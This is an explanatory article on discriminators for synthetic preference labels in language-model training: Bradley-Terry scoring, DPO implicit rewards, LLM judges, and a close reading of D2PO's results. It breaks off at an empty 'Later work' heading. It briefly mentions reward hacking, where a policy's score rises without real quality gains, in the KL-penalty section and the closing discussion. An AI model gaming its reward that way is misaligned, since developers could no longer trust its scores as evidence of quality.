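# Choosing the discriminator for synthetic preference labels in language model training

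## What is a discriminator, and how does it label preference pairs?

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Developers use it to improve qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as tone, helpfulness or a sensible length. They take two responses to the same prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model so that the better one becomes more probable relative to the other. The prompt and its two responses, one marked as *chosen* and the other as *rejected*, form a *preference pair*. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

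People labeled preference pairs in early systems, but models now produce most of the labels. The *discriminator* is the model that decides which of two responses is better. It may be a model built to output a score, a second language model trained on preferences, a general-purpose chatbot with a grading prompt, or the policy itself. These discriminators base their decisions on different quantities, and two of them can give the same pair opposite labels.

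### The training loop

Labels enter training through a short loop. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, write it out for a method that also collects fresh labels from a trusted source along the way. Without that addition it runs as follows:

1. Draw a prompt from a fixed collection.
2. Sample two responses to it from the policy. Sampling is random, so the two normally differ.
3. Score both with the discriminator. The response with the higher score becomes the chosen one, the other the rejected one.
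4. Update the policy on this pair.
5. Go back to the first step with the updated policy.

Real implementations process a batch of prompts at a time, but nothing else changes.

Step 4 changes the model that generates the responses in step 2, which causes much of the difficulty in choosing a discriminator. Responses sampled from the current policy are *on-policy*, so what counts as on-policy changes during training. If training makes the policy more long-winded, a discriminator that learned from short responses must label long ones. Such a difference between the responses a discriminator learned from and those it must now label is a *distribution shift*. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) calls a scoring model in this position "stale".

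The alternative is to work *offline*, from a dataset generated and labelled in advance. The training method direct preference optimisation (DPO) began this way. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe sampling pairs from the starting model, having people label them, and training on the fixed result. They add that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset, in which case the responses may come from another model.

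Some approaches fall between these two. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts responses as on-policy if they come from the policy or a recent checkpoint of it, and describes a compromise in which developers generate one on-policy batch before training starts and mix it with older data. This avoids calling a labeller at every step, but the responses become outdated as the policy changes.

"Online" is also ambiguous in this literature. A run can sample new responses at every step but label them with a discriminator trained entirely before the run began. Singhal and colleagues describe such a run as online with respect to the policy but not with respect to preferences.

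### Gold and silver labels, and why models make them

A *gold label* is a preference from whatever source a study treats as correct, though that source may be wrong. A *silver label* is a cheaper one from a discriminator that imitates the gold source. Singhal and colleagues use a short program as the gold source for some of their tasks, such as one that counts the different nouns in a response. For a chat task, they use ratings from GPT-4, a large commercial model. Lee and colleagues treat human preferences as gold and measure how well a language model's labels match them. A language model's judgement can therefore be gold in one paper and silver in another, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which source supplied the gold labels.

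The main reason to use models as labellers is that they cost less than people. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025, current version September 2026) puts a human preference label at about a dollar or more, with some prompts costing over ten dollars, and a model's label at under a cent. Human labels therefore cost roughly 100 times as much or more. Lee and colleagues had earlier estimated a gap of somewhat over ten times. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, add that human labels are hardest to afford in expert fields and in domains where data is scarce.

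Human annotation can also be too slow for on-policy training, which needs labels for responses the model has just generated. Few developers can keep annotators waiting for the next batch. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and related methods are now synthetic, with a strong model rating other models' outputs.

A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the change as replacing the probability that a person would prefer the first response to the second with the probability that a model would. How closely the two probabilities agree and how any disagreement affects the policy are empirical questions.

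Preference pairs can be labeled without a discriminator. Lambert reports that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 took every chosen response from a large model and every rejected response from a small one of the same family, so knowing which model wrote a response was enough to label it. This method works only when the two responses come from different models and the developers know which model is stronger. The loop above draws both responses from the policy, so it needs a discriminator to evaluate them.

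### From scores to probabilities

Most discriminators give each response a number, and most training methods need to connect such numbers to labels. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score, or *reward*, of a response. The model sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at

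$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and the amount added can vary from prompt to prompt. Scores trained this way can therefore be used to compare two responses to the same prompt, but scores for responses to different prompts are not necessarily comparable.

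To train a scoring model, one starts from labelled pairs and looks for scores that make the observed labels probable. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. If the model scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the chosen response ahead by 2, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it has them the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 2.13. Minimising it pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones, hard where the order is wrong and gently where it is already right.

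Labels can record the labelling model's uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use labels such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other, and train the scoring model to reproduce those values.

### How DPO turns a policy into a scorer

In the older recipe, a scoring model trained with this loss goes on to guide reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the scoring model rates them, and the policy shifts towards whatever rates highly. Developers add a penalty for straying from a fixed *reference* model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood at the start. In symbols, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

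$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty equal to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, multiplied by a constant $\beta$ that sets the penalty's strength. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind that are scored reliably, which gives some protection against reward hacking, where the score rises but quality does not.

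Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that this problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference according to reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the policy equals $\pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$.

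As a recipe for building a policy the formula is useless, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response and, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, observe, nobody can enumerate those. But one can read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

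The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains goes straight into the loss from the previous section, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the ideal one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\lambda(y^+) - \lambda(y^-)]\big),$$

where $\lambda(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the amount by which the policy's log-probability for a response exceeds the reference's.

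The DPO loss trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate scoring model. According to Xiao and colleagues, DPO keeps two models in memory during training, the policy and the reference, while the classic reinforcement learning pipeline keeps four.

The quantity inside the loss is what matters for labelling. Any model trained with DPO assigns every response a score,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\lambda(y),$$

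which goes by the name of *implicit reward*. Nobody trained a scorer, yet one is there to use. The score measures how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference does. That is a different thing from how probable the response is. A stock phrase that both models produce all the time has an implicit reward near zero, while an unusual sentence that training has made ten times likelier has a high one, even if it remains rare.

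A chosen response can have a negative score. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, but lowers the rejected one's further. Both implicit rewards are then negative, and the ranking is still correct because the chosen response has the higher one.

### How each discriminator scores a response

An *explicit reward model* is a language model with an added output layer that scores responses. A language model normally turns its internal state, a long list of numbers summarising the text so far, into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). An explicit reward model instead feeds the state at the end of the response into the added layer, which returns a single number. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) writes this score as $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$, where $h_{x,y}$ is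 the internal state after prompt and response and $u$ is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of $h_{x,y}$. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts both the underlying model and the new layer. According to Lambert, it is common to make only one pass over the data, since more passes risk overfitting.

A *separate DPO copy* needs no new layer. Developers train a second instance of the starting model with DPO on labelled pairs and use it only to compute implicit rewards, not to generate text. To score a response, they run it through the copy and the reference model, sum the token log-probabilities from each, subtract the reference model's sum from the copy's, and multiply the difference by $\beta$. Razin and colleagues stress how similar the copy is to an explicit reward model, since the two can share the starting model, the data and the loss, and differ only in how they compute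 the reward.

The *self-discriminator* uses the same formula with the policy's own current probabilities. It adds the least computation of any arrangement, because the DPO update already needs those log-probabilities. Lambert's sample code for the DPO loss also computes the implicit rewards of both responses, but only for logging.

If the reference is the policy's own starting point, the two models are identical before the first update, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for every response and every implicit reward is zero. The policy therefore has to learn something from gold labels before it can rank responses. Singhal and colleagues start by training their policies with DPO on 1,600 gold pairs.

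An *LLM (large language model) judge* is a language model that gives its verdict in words or digits in reply to a prompt. It may be off-the-shelf or specially trained for the task, and it may write out reasoning first. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts the ways of getting a label from a judge by how many responses the judge reads at once and how its output is processed.

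The simplest method is to show the judge one response at a time, ask for a mark out of five or ten, and take the digit it outputs. If two responses get different marks, the one with the higher mark becomes the preferred response. Often the marks are the same and the pair gets no label. Melikidze and colleagues attribute these ties to language models' tendency to favour high numbers, so that two decent responses both get a 5.

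A finer version looks behind the digit. Before a language model outputs a token it computes a probability for every possible token, the digits included. Instead of taking the most probable digit, one can average over all of them:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \cdot P(k \mid x, y),$$

where $P(k \mid x,y)$ is the judge's probability for the digit $k$, rescaled so that the five add up to one. Suppose that for one response a judge puts 0.6 on the digit 4 and 0.4 on 5, and for another 0.8 on 4 and 0.2 on 3. The top digit is 4 both times, a tie. The expected scores are 4.4 and 3.8, and the tie is gone. Melikidze and colleagues compute such a score separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and average the four. They tell the judge to output the digit and nothing else. Lee and colleagues use the same idea with a scale from 1 to 10.

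The judge can also compare the two responses directly. Lee and colleagues put both in one prompt, labelled 1 and 2, ask which is better, and read off the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". Language models can favour one position regardless of which response is in it, so the standard remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed, and average the probabilities. Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, so A is labelled the better response. Counting only the winner of each round would have produced a tie.

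Labeling takes two steps if the judge reasons before giving a verdict. In Lee and colleagues' version, the model writes an explanation, then gives its verdict in response to a second prompt that includes the explanation.

These categories overlap. Razin and colleagues mention a type of reward model in which a language model is prompted to say whether a response is good, and the probability of the token "Yes" is the score. This is close to using the language model as a judge. The policy can also grade its own responses, either with its implicit reward, as in Singhal and colleagues' work, or by answering a grading prompt like any other judge. Papers on "self-rewarding" models often mean the prompted method. Singhal and colleagues point out that the implicit reward, which is based on likelihoods, can give usable scores even from models too weak to grade well when prompted.

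### One pair, two labels

A small example shows how two discriminators can part ways. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and two responses to the same prompt, with these natural-log probabilities under a DPO-trained policy and its reference, and these scores from an explicit reward model:

| | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | −42 | −45 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.4 |
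| Response B | −60 | −61 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 1.1 |

Training has raised the log-probability of A by 3 and that of B by 1, making A about 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model and B just under 3 times as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.3 and 0.1, a difference of 0.2. The Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred is therefore $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$, so A is labeled the chosen response.

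The label does not depend on A being far more probable than B (−42 against −60). B may be less probable only because it is longer. If the reference had given B −65 instead of −61, B's implicit reward would have been 0.5 and B would have won, even though it would still be much less probable than A.

The explicit reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.1. The difference is −0.7, so the probability that A is preferred is $\sigma(-0.7) = 0.33$, and B becomes the chosen response.

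The choice of discriminator now determines the direction of the policy's update. DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+))$, which is large when the policy's implicit reward ranks the rejected response higher. If the policy labels the pair itself, this factor is $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.45$, and the update widens the existing gap in implicit reward. If the explicit reward model labels it, the factor is $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$, and the update works against the policy's current ranking.

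This holds in general for a self-discriminator that uses the same $\beta$ and reference as the loss. It marks the response with the higher implicit reward as chosen, so the weight never exceeds one half. Its labels therefore cannot reverse the model's own ordering of a pair, though labels from an outside discriminator can.

Step 3 of the loop records only which response won, not the sizes of the scores, so ordinary DPO treats a narrow win exactly like a large one. In the example, changing $\beta$ to 0.5 would raise the probability for A from 0.55 to 0.73 but leave the label unchanged. A discriminator in this role only has to rank the two responses correctly, so a single measure can compare very different kinds of discriminator.

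### Label accuracy

That measure is *label accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the discriminator agrees with the gold label. Razin and colleagues define it for a set $S$ of gold-labelled pairs as

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-) \in S} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)\big] \Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A correct ordering earns a full point, a tie half a point and a wrong ordering nothing. Random guessing averages 0.5, and so does a discriminator that scores every response the same, such as the untrained self-discriminator above. If the gold source favours B in the worked example, the explicit reward model earns a point there and the implicit reward earns none.

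Conventions for measuring a discriminator's accuracy differ in ways that can change the result. Singhal and colleagues discard pairs that the gold source labels as ties. Lee and colleagues first round a judge's soft preference to a binary label, so a judge that assigns the correct response a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one that assigns it 0.99.

The choice of $S$ matters more. Many published accuracies come from a fixed test set, often made of responses from models unrelated to the policy. Singhal and colleagues instead measure agreement on pairs sampled from the current policy, repeatedly during training. The loop depends on accuracy on these pairs because they are the ones it has to label. A discriminator can do well on a fixed benchmark and badly on the policy's latest responses.

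### Three separate choices

Phrases like "a reward model" or "a self-rewarding policy" sound like single options. Each bundles together answers to three questions: how the discriminator computes its score, which data trains it, and whether it changes while the policy trains. The usual arrangements answer them like this:

| Discriminator | How it computes the score | Data that trains it | Does it change during policy training? |
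|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed explicit reward model | Added output layer | Gold labels collected beforehand | No |
| Refreshed explicit reward model | Added output layer | Gold labels collected beforehand and during the run | Yes, when new gold labels arrive |
| Separate DPO copy | Implicit reward | Gold labels | Optional |
| Self-discriminator | Implicit reward | Gold labels and its own silver labels | Yes, at every policy update |
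| Off-the-shelf LLM judge | Score tokens or direct comparison | General-purpose training | No |

Developers can combine many types of discriminator with different ways of updating them. They can freeze an explicit reward model or a separate DPO copy, or keep training it. Singhal and colleagues keep updating their discriminator with new gold labels and never train it on silver ones. A developer could also fine-tune an LLM judge on gold pairs, or replace it halfway through a run.

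A system may contain a scoring model that is constantly updated but doesn't label any pairs. Melikidze and colleagues retrain a reward model after every batch, but they use it to choose which responses to compare. A fixed LLM judge decides which response wins, so the judge is the discriminator.

The self-discriminator allows no such freedom. Freezing it turns it into a separate copy, and keeping silver labels out of its training would also keep them out of the policy's, which would defeat their purpose. Switching from a fixed reward model to a self-discriminator therefore changes the scoring formula, the training data and the updating all at once, and if the policy turns out worse, any of the three could be the cause. The separate DPO copy helps isolate the cause, even for someone who would never deploy one. When it is trained and refreshed on the same gold labels as an explicit reward model,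 the two differ only in how they compute the score. The separate copy uses the same scoring formula as the self-discriminator, so a gap between those two must come from the data and the updating.

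## Should the discriminator be kept separate from the policy?

Using the policy as its own discriminator saves developers from training and running a second model. Singhal and colleagues tested what developers give up by doing this. Their method, D2PO (discriminator-guided DPO), trains the policy on many silver labels and a few gold ones, and can use different discriminators. They tried an explicit reward model, a separate DPO copy and the policy itself as the discriminator, with the same number of gold labels each time.

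The method relies on a guess that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them. With only a few thousand gold labels, a model may learn to recognise a better response well before it learns to produce one. If so, a discriminator trained on a small number of gold labels can produce a much larger number of usable silver labels.

### How D2PO works

The policy and the discriminator both start by training on the same 1,600 gold pairs. After that, two phases alternate.

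The silver phase is the ordinary loop of sampling, labelling and DPO updates, except that the pairs also go into a pool.

In the gold phase, the algorithm sends the gold source the pairs in the pool with the smallest score gap $|R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)|$, where $R$ is the discriminator's score. These are the discriminator's least confident predictions. The discriminator and the policy both train on the new gold labels. The algorithm then empties the pool and returns to the silver phase.

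Because a separate discriminator never trains on silver labels, its mistakes reach the policy but do not come back to it as training data.

Singhal and colleagues generally found that selecting pairs at random worked about as well as choosing the closest pairs, and on one task they used random selection because it worked better. Their released code runs the discriminator as a separate server process, which the policy's training script calls to get labels. The example settings request 16 gold labels at a time and make four passes over each batch.

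Three simpler methods are special cases of this loop and serve as baselines. Without the gold phase, the loop is online DPO with a fixed reward model. If the gold source labels every pair, it is online DPO on gold labels alone. If the responses also come from the starting model instead of the current policy, it is ordinary offline DPO.

### Tasks with a known right answer

Four of the tasks have a scoring rule that a computer can apply to any response, so gold labels are free and exact. Singhal and colleagues still ration them, to imitate a setting where labels cost money.

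| Task | Gold score of a response | Policy size | Gold pairs during the run | Silver pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | Number of different nouns in 50 tokens | 125M | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Word Collector | How many of 30 listed words appear in about 50 words | 125M | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Contrastive Distillation | Log-probability under a 1.3B model minus log-probability under a 125M model | 125M | 2,000 | 64,000 |
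| Math Expressions | Minus the number of edits separating the response from the correct working | 1.3B | 2,000 | 32,000 |

The sizes are parameter counts, in millions (M) or billions (B), and all the models are from the OPT family. The 1,600 starting pairs are in addition to the gold pairs in the table. Word Collector gives one point for each listed word, so its maximum is 30. The maximum on Math Expressions is 0, for a response that solves the expression step by step without error.

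These tasks do not reward good writing. One response that scores 40 on Unique Nouns answers a request for a time-tracking app with a string of unconnected nouns. But the rule still counts the nouns in such a response correctly, which is an advantage for this kind of experiment. A learned gold source is not guaranteed to stay accurate on such responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which trains a large model on story preferences to serve as its gold source, points out that agreement with the labels on a fixed set of stories does not show that the model's preferences will be reliable on what a policy writes later.

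The fifth setting is closer to ordinary use. A 7B-parameter Llama 2 model answers chat prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 5. Each run has a budget of 500 gold labels, which cost $60 in total. They come in batches of 100, each with 1,280 silver pairs. In a variant with a budget of 3,000 labels, the existing reward model EurusRM replaces GPT-4 as the source of gold labels.

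### What fresh responses and fresh labels add

Singhal and colleagues first compared methods that get all their gold labels in advance, and gave them plenty: 50,000 pairs. One of the methods is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy on the reward model's scores directly and does not turn them into pairwise labels. The final gold scores were as follows, with higher being better:

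| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO with a fixed reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Offline and online DPO use the same loss and start from the same gold labels. Online DPO does better on every task because it trains on the policy's own current responses, which the reward model labels. PPO also uses a reward model, but it does worse than online DPO on every task and worse than offline DPO on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation.

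On Word Collector, though, the best method in the table scores only 7.8 out of 30 after 50,000 gold labels. Online DPO on gold labels alone scores 16.2 with 5,600, because it uses 4,000 of them on responses the policy generates during training. On this task, then, how recent the labels are matters much more than how many there are.

With the same number of gold labels as that stronger baseline, D2PO ended higher on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation and reached the ceiling sooner on Unique Nouns, averaged over three runs. It had no clear advantage on Math Expressions.

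Singhal and colleagues highlight that D2PO needs around 100 gold labels to reach a score that the gold-only baseline needs 300 to reach. They attribute this result to Word Collector and give the score as about 35, which cannot be right because the task's maximum is 30 and the baseline's best result was 16.2. The figure probably belongs to Unique Nouns, where scores in the thirties are common.

One might object that D2PO simply trains the policy for longer. On Word Collector it has 64,000 silver pairs to learn from, against 4,000 gold pairs for the baseline. Singhal and colleagues checked this by letting the baseline reuse each batch of gold pairs:

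| Passes over each gold batch | Pairs processed | Final score on Word Collector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 32,000 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 64,000 | 2.1 |

Sixteen passes over the same pairs match D2PO's amount of training, but the policy collapses. Mixing in older gold pairs did not help either, with a best score of 14.5. Silver labels therefore help by adding new pairs, which repetition cannot do. They can help even when many are wrong, provided the discriminator stays better than chance.

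### A fixed reward model loses its accuracy

Whether the discriminator stays better than chance depends on whether it is updated as the policy trains. Singhal and colleagues trained a policy against a fixed copy of the reward model trained on 50,000 pairs, and measured how accurately it labeled pairs from the current policy. Accuracy fell on most of the tasks, especially Word Collector and Math Expressions. At some points it was about 50%, no better than chance.

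More data of the same kind would not necessarily have helped, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Even with unlimited data, a reward model fitted to one policy's responses is at best the closest approximation to the true reward on those responses. If the model cannot represent the true reward exactly, the closest approximation on a later policy's responses will usually be different.

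For example, suppose that in Word Collector, early responses containing the word "information" tend to contain other listed words as well. A reward model could then rank early pairs fairly well from that word alone. Training against this reward model would teach the policy to use "information" in every response, after which the word would no longer help distinguish better responses from worse ones.

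Harder pairs may explain only part of the fall. As a policy improves, its two responses to a prompt may become more alike, which would make them harder for any discriminator to rank. If that were the only cause, an updated reward model and one kept from the start of the run would both become less accurate. But in the D2PO runs, the regularly updated reward model stayed above chance and sometimes became more accurate as training went on, despite being trained on far fewer gold labels. The reward model from the start of the run, tested on the same pairs, often lagged behind.

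With EurusRM as the gold source and a 7B policy, updating helped earlier in training, but the gain was smaller. Results from other methods also support updating. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), continually adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses made PPO training faster and improved the policy's true reward. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) used online DPO with a fixed model that scores an agent's individual steps. When that model had been trained on only 10,000 attempts, its scores kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell.

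Decay is not inevitable, however. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7B-parameter policy against a judge that had never seen that policy's answers, and compared the judge's scores with an answer key on all 25,600 samples of a run. The average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, and the judge scored a correct answer above an incorrect one about 96% of the time. This was an easier case than Word Collector in at least two respects. The run was much shorter than most of the D2PO runs, which lasted around 2,000 steps, and its answers were simply right or wrong. Still, the result means that developers have to measure how fast a particular discriminator decays instead of assuming that it will decay quickly.

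### Three discriminators in the same loop

The discriminator needs fresh gold labels, but this alone does not require a separate model. The self-discriminator gets them too, because the policy trains on every gold label that the algorithm collects. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran D2PO with each of the three discriminators on equal amounts of data.

The explicit reward model and the separate DPO copy produced about equally good policies. The self-discriminator failed to converge on Unique Nouns, was unstable and scored low on Math Expressions, and did poorly on Word Collector, but it was the best of the three on Contrastive Distillation.

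The two separate models nearly tied, which suggests that the scoring formula made little difference to the final policy in this experiment. One formula may still label more accurately than the other. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), for instance, cites findings that implicit rewards may generalise worse than explicit ones under distribution shift.

The case for keeping the discriminator separate is based on a comparison between the DPO copy and the self-discriminator, which use the same scoring formula and gold labels. The copy was the better choice on three of the four tasks.

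### How quickly each adapts to new labels

Because the policy changes during training, it matters how much the discriminator learns from a few new labels. Singhal and colleagues tested this for the two separate discriminators in an appendix. They collected responses from the first 6.25% of D2PO runs and trained each discriminator on 5 or 50 gold pairs from them. They then tested it on 250 other pairs from the same stretch, and on pairs from the next 6.25%, after the policy had changed. Both discriminators had the same initial training data and equal accuracy on the original test sets.

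The arrows in the table show label accuracy in percent with 0, 5 and 50 new labels.

| Task | Discriminator | Same stretch of training | Next stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | DPO copy | 56 → 56 → 56.5 | 56 → 56 → 56 |
| Word Collector | Reward model | 60 → 61 → 62 | 57 → 59.5 → 60 |
| Contrastive Distillation | DPO copy | 44 → 44 → 44 | 44 → 44 → 44 |
| Contrastive Distillation | Reward model | 43 → 57 → 57 | 53 → 57 → 55 |
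| Unique Nouns | DPO copy | 54 → 54 → 54 | 41 → 41 → 41 |
| Unique Nouns | Reward model | 48 → 56.5 → 56 | 48 → 56 → 56 |

The reward model gains up to 14 points of accuracy from five labels, while the DPO copy's accuracy hardly changes. Singhal and colleagues call this initial evidence, which seems right. With 250 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, so the Word Collector gains could be noise. The gain on Contrastive Distillation, from 43% to 57%, is too large to be noise, but the model may not have learned much. It would make the same gain if it had been relying on some cue, such as length, and reversed the cue's direction.

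The DPO copy's accuracy changes by at most half a point after 50 labels, so its rankings have probably barely changed. The training settings could be the cause, since Singhal and colleagues used the same learning rate for both kinds of discriminator, and the best rate for one may not suit the other. Their explanation is that the reward model's objective is more purely about telling responses apart.

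All these accuracies are low. No discriminator in the table gets above 62%, and several do worse than chance. Yet both kinds supported successful D2PO runs, where they received hundreds or thousands of gold labels rather than 50. The DPO copy's slow start evidently did not ruin the policies it labelled for.

### Do noisy labels contaminate the self-discriminator?

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the self-discriminator fails because noisy silver labels feed back into the policy and make it worse at discriminating. This is plausible because a DPO step on a self-labelled pair widens whatever gap in implicit reward the policy already has. The policy becomes more confident in its ranking even when that ranking is wrong, which makes it more likely to repeat the mistake on similar pairs.

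There are few gold labels to undo this damage. On Word Collector, the policy trains on 16 silver pairs for every gold one. If 60% of the silver labels are correct, the policy sees six or seven wrong labels for each gold label. A separate discriminator with the same accuracy produces just as many wrong labels, but it doesn't train on them before labeling the next batch.

The experiment supports part of this explanation quite well. The self-discriminator differs from the DPO copy mainly in being trained on silver labels. Their settings also differ in smaller ways, such as a learning rate half as high for the policy, but the silver training very likely caused the poor results on three tasks.

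It is less certain that *errors* in the silver labels do the harm, though two further observations are consistent with this. On Contrastive Distillation, Singhal and colleagues found that training failed when the share of gold labels was smaller. In the ordinary D2PO runs, the policy's implicit reward was often less accurate than the reward model that labelled its data. The second observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would also expect it if judging is easier to learn than writing.

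Contrastive Distillation doesn't fit the theory well. In the main experiments, it had 32 silver pairs for every gold one, twice the ratio of any other synthetic task. The self-discriminator did best on it, but should have done worst if the proportion of noisy labels decided the outcome.

A defender of the theory could reply that the silver labels on this task were less noisy because the implicit reward matches the gold score, but this match cannot be the whole explanation. The gold score is a difference between two models' log-probabilities, which is the same form as the implicit reward, and the policy starts from the 125M model that the scoring rule uses as its smaller model. If that model is also the reference, a policy that reproduced the 1.3B model's probabilities would have an implicit reward of exactly $\beta$ times the gold score and would rank every pair correctly. But the separate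 DPO copy uses the same formula, and it did not win on this task and ranked only 44% of pairs correctly in the adaptation test.

Training can also collapse when every label is correct. The gold-only baseline fell to 2.1 on Word Collector after 16 passes over its correct labels. Something similar may happen with a self-discriminator, because its silver labels always reinforce the policy's existing preferences. A separate model's labels sometimes contradict those preferences, which could keep training stable even when the labels are no more accurate.

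A further run could distinguish these explanations by training the separate DPO copy on the same large number of extra pairs, but with labels from the scoring rule, which is free to use on these tasks. If the copy still labelled well, label errors would be the likely cause of the self-discriminator's deterioration, whereas if the copy got worse, the likely cause would be the number of updates. Singhal and colleagues report no such run, so noisy labels remain a reasonable hypothesis for a well-supported effect.

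### Do the results hold for larger models?

The comparison of the three discriminators covers only the synthetic tasks, three of which use a policy with 125 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. The main results average just three runs. A larger policy starts out as a better judge, which could make self-labelling safer, but it could also be better at finding responses that its own implicit reward overrates. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

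The chat experiments do use a 7B policy, but they compare D2PO with other training methods and not with a self-discriminator. On the gold score, D2PO got further than the alternatives within its budget. The picture is less clear on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark that Singhal and colleagues used as a check. It reports how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length:

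| Model | Gold source | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 7.34 |
| Online DPO, fixed reward model | Labels collected in advance | 8.10 |
| Online DPO, gold labels only | GPT-4 | 6.37 |
| D2PO | GPT-4 | 8.26 |
| Online DPO | EurusRM | 10.43 |
| D2PO | EurusRM | 6.34 |

D2PO beats online DPO with GPT-4 gold labels but clearly loses to it with EurusRM gold labels. Singhal and colleagues see no consistent pattern, which they attribute to gold scores that do not necessarily match what AlpacaEval rewards. They also say that performance does not degrade, though two of the five trained models, one of them trained with D2PO, score about one point below the starting model. These drops may not mean much, but the table gives no evidence that D2PO improves chat models in general.

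They also chose checkpoints by gold score for online DPO but by the discriminator's own score for D2PO. The second rule is convenient in practice because it needs no extra gold labels, but it makes the two methods' win rates harder to compare.

### Later work

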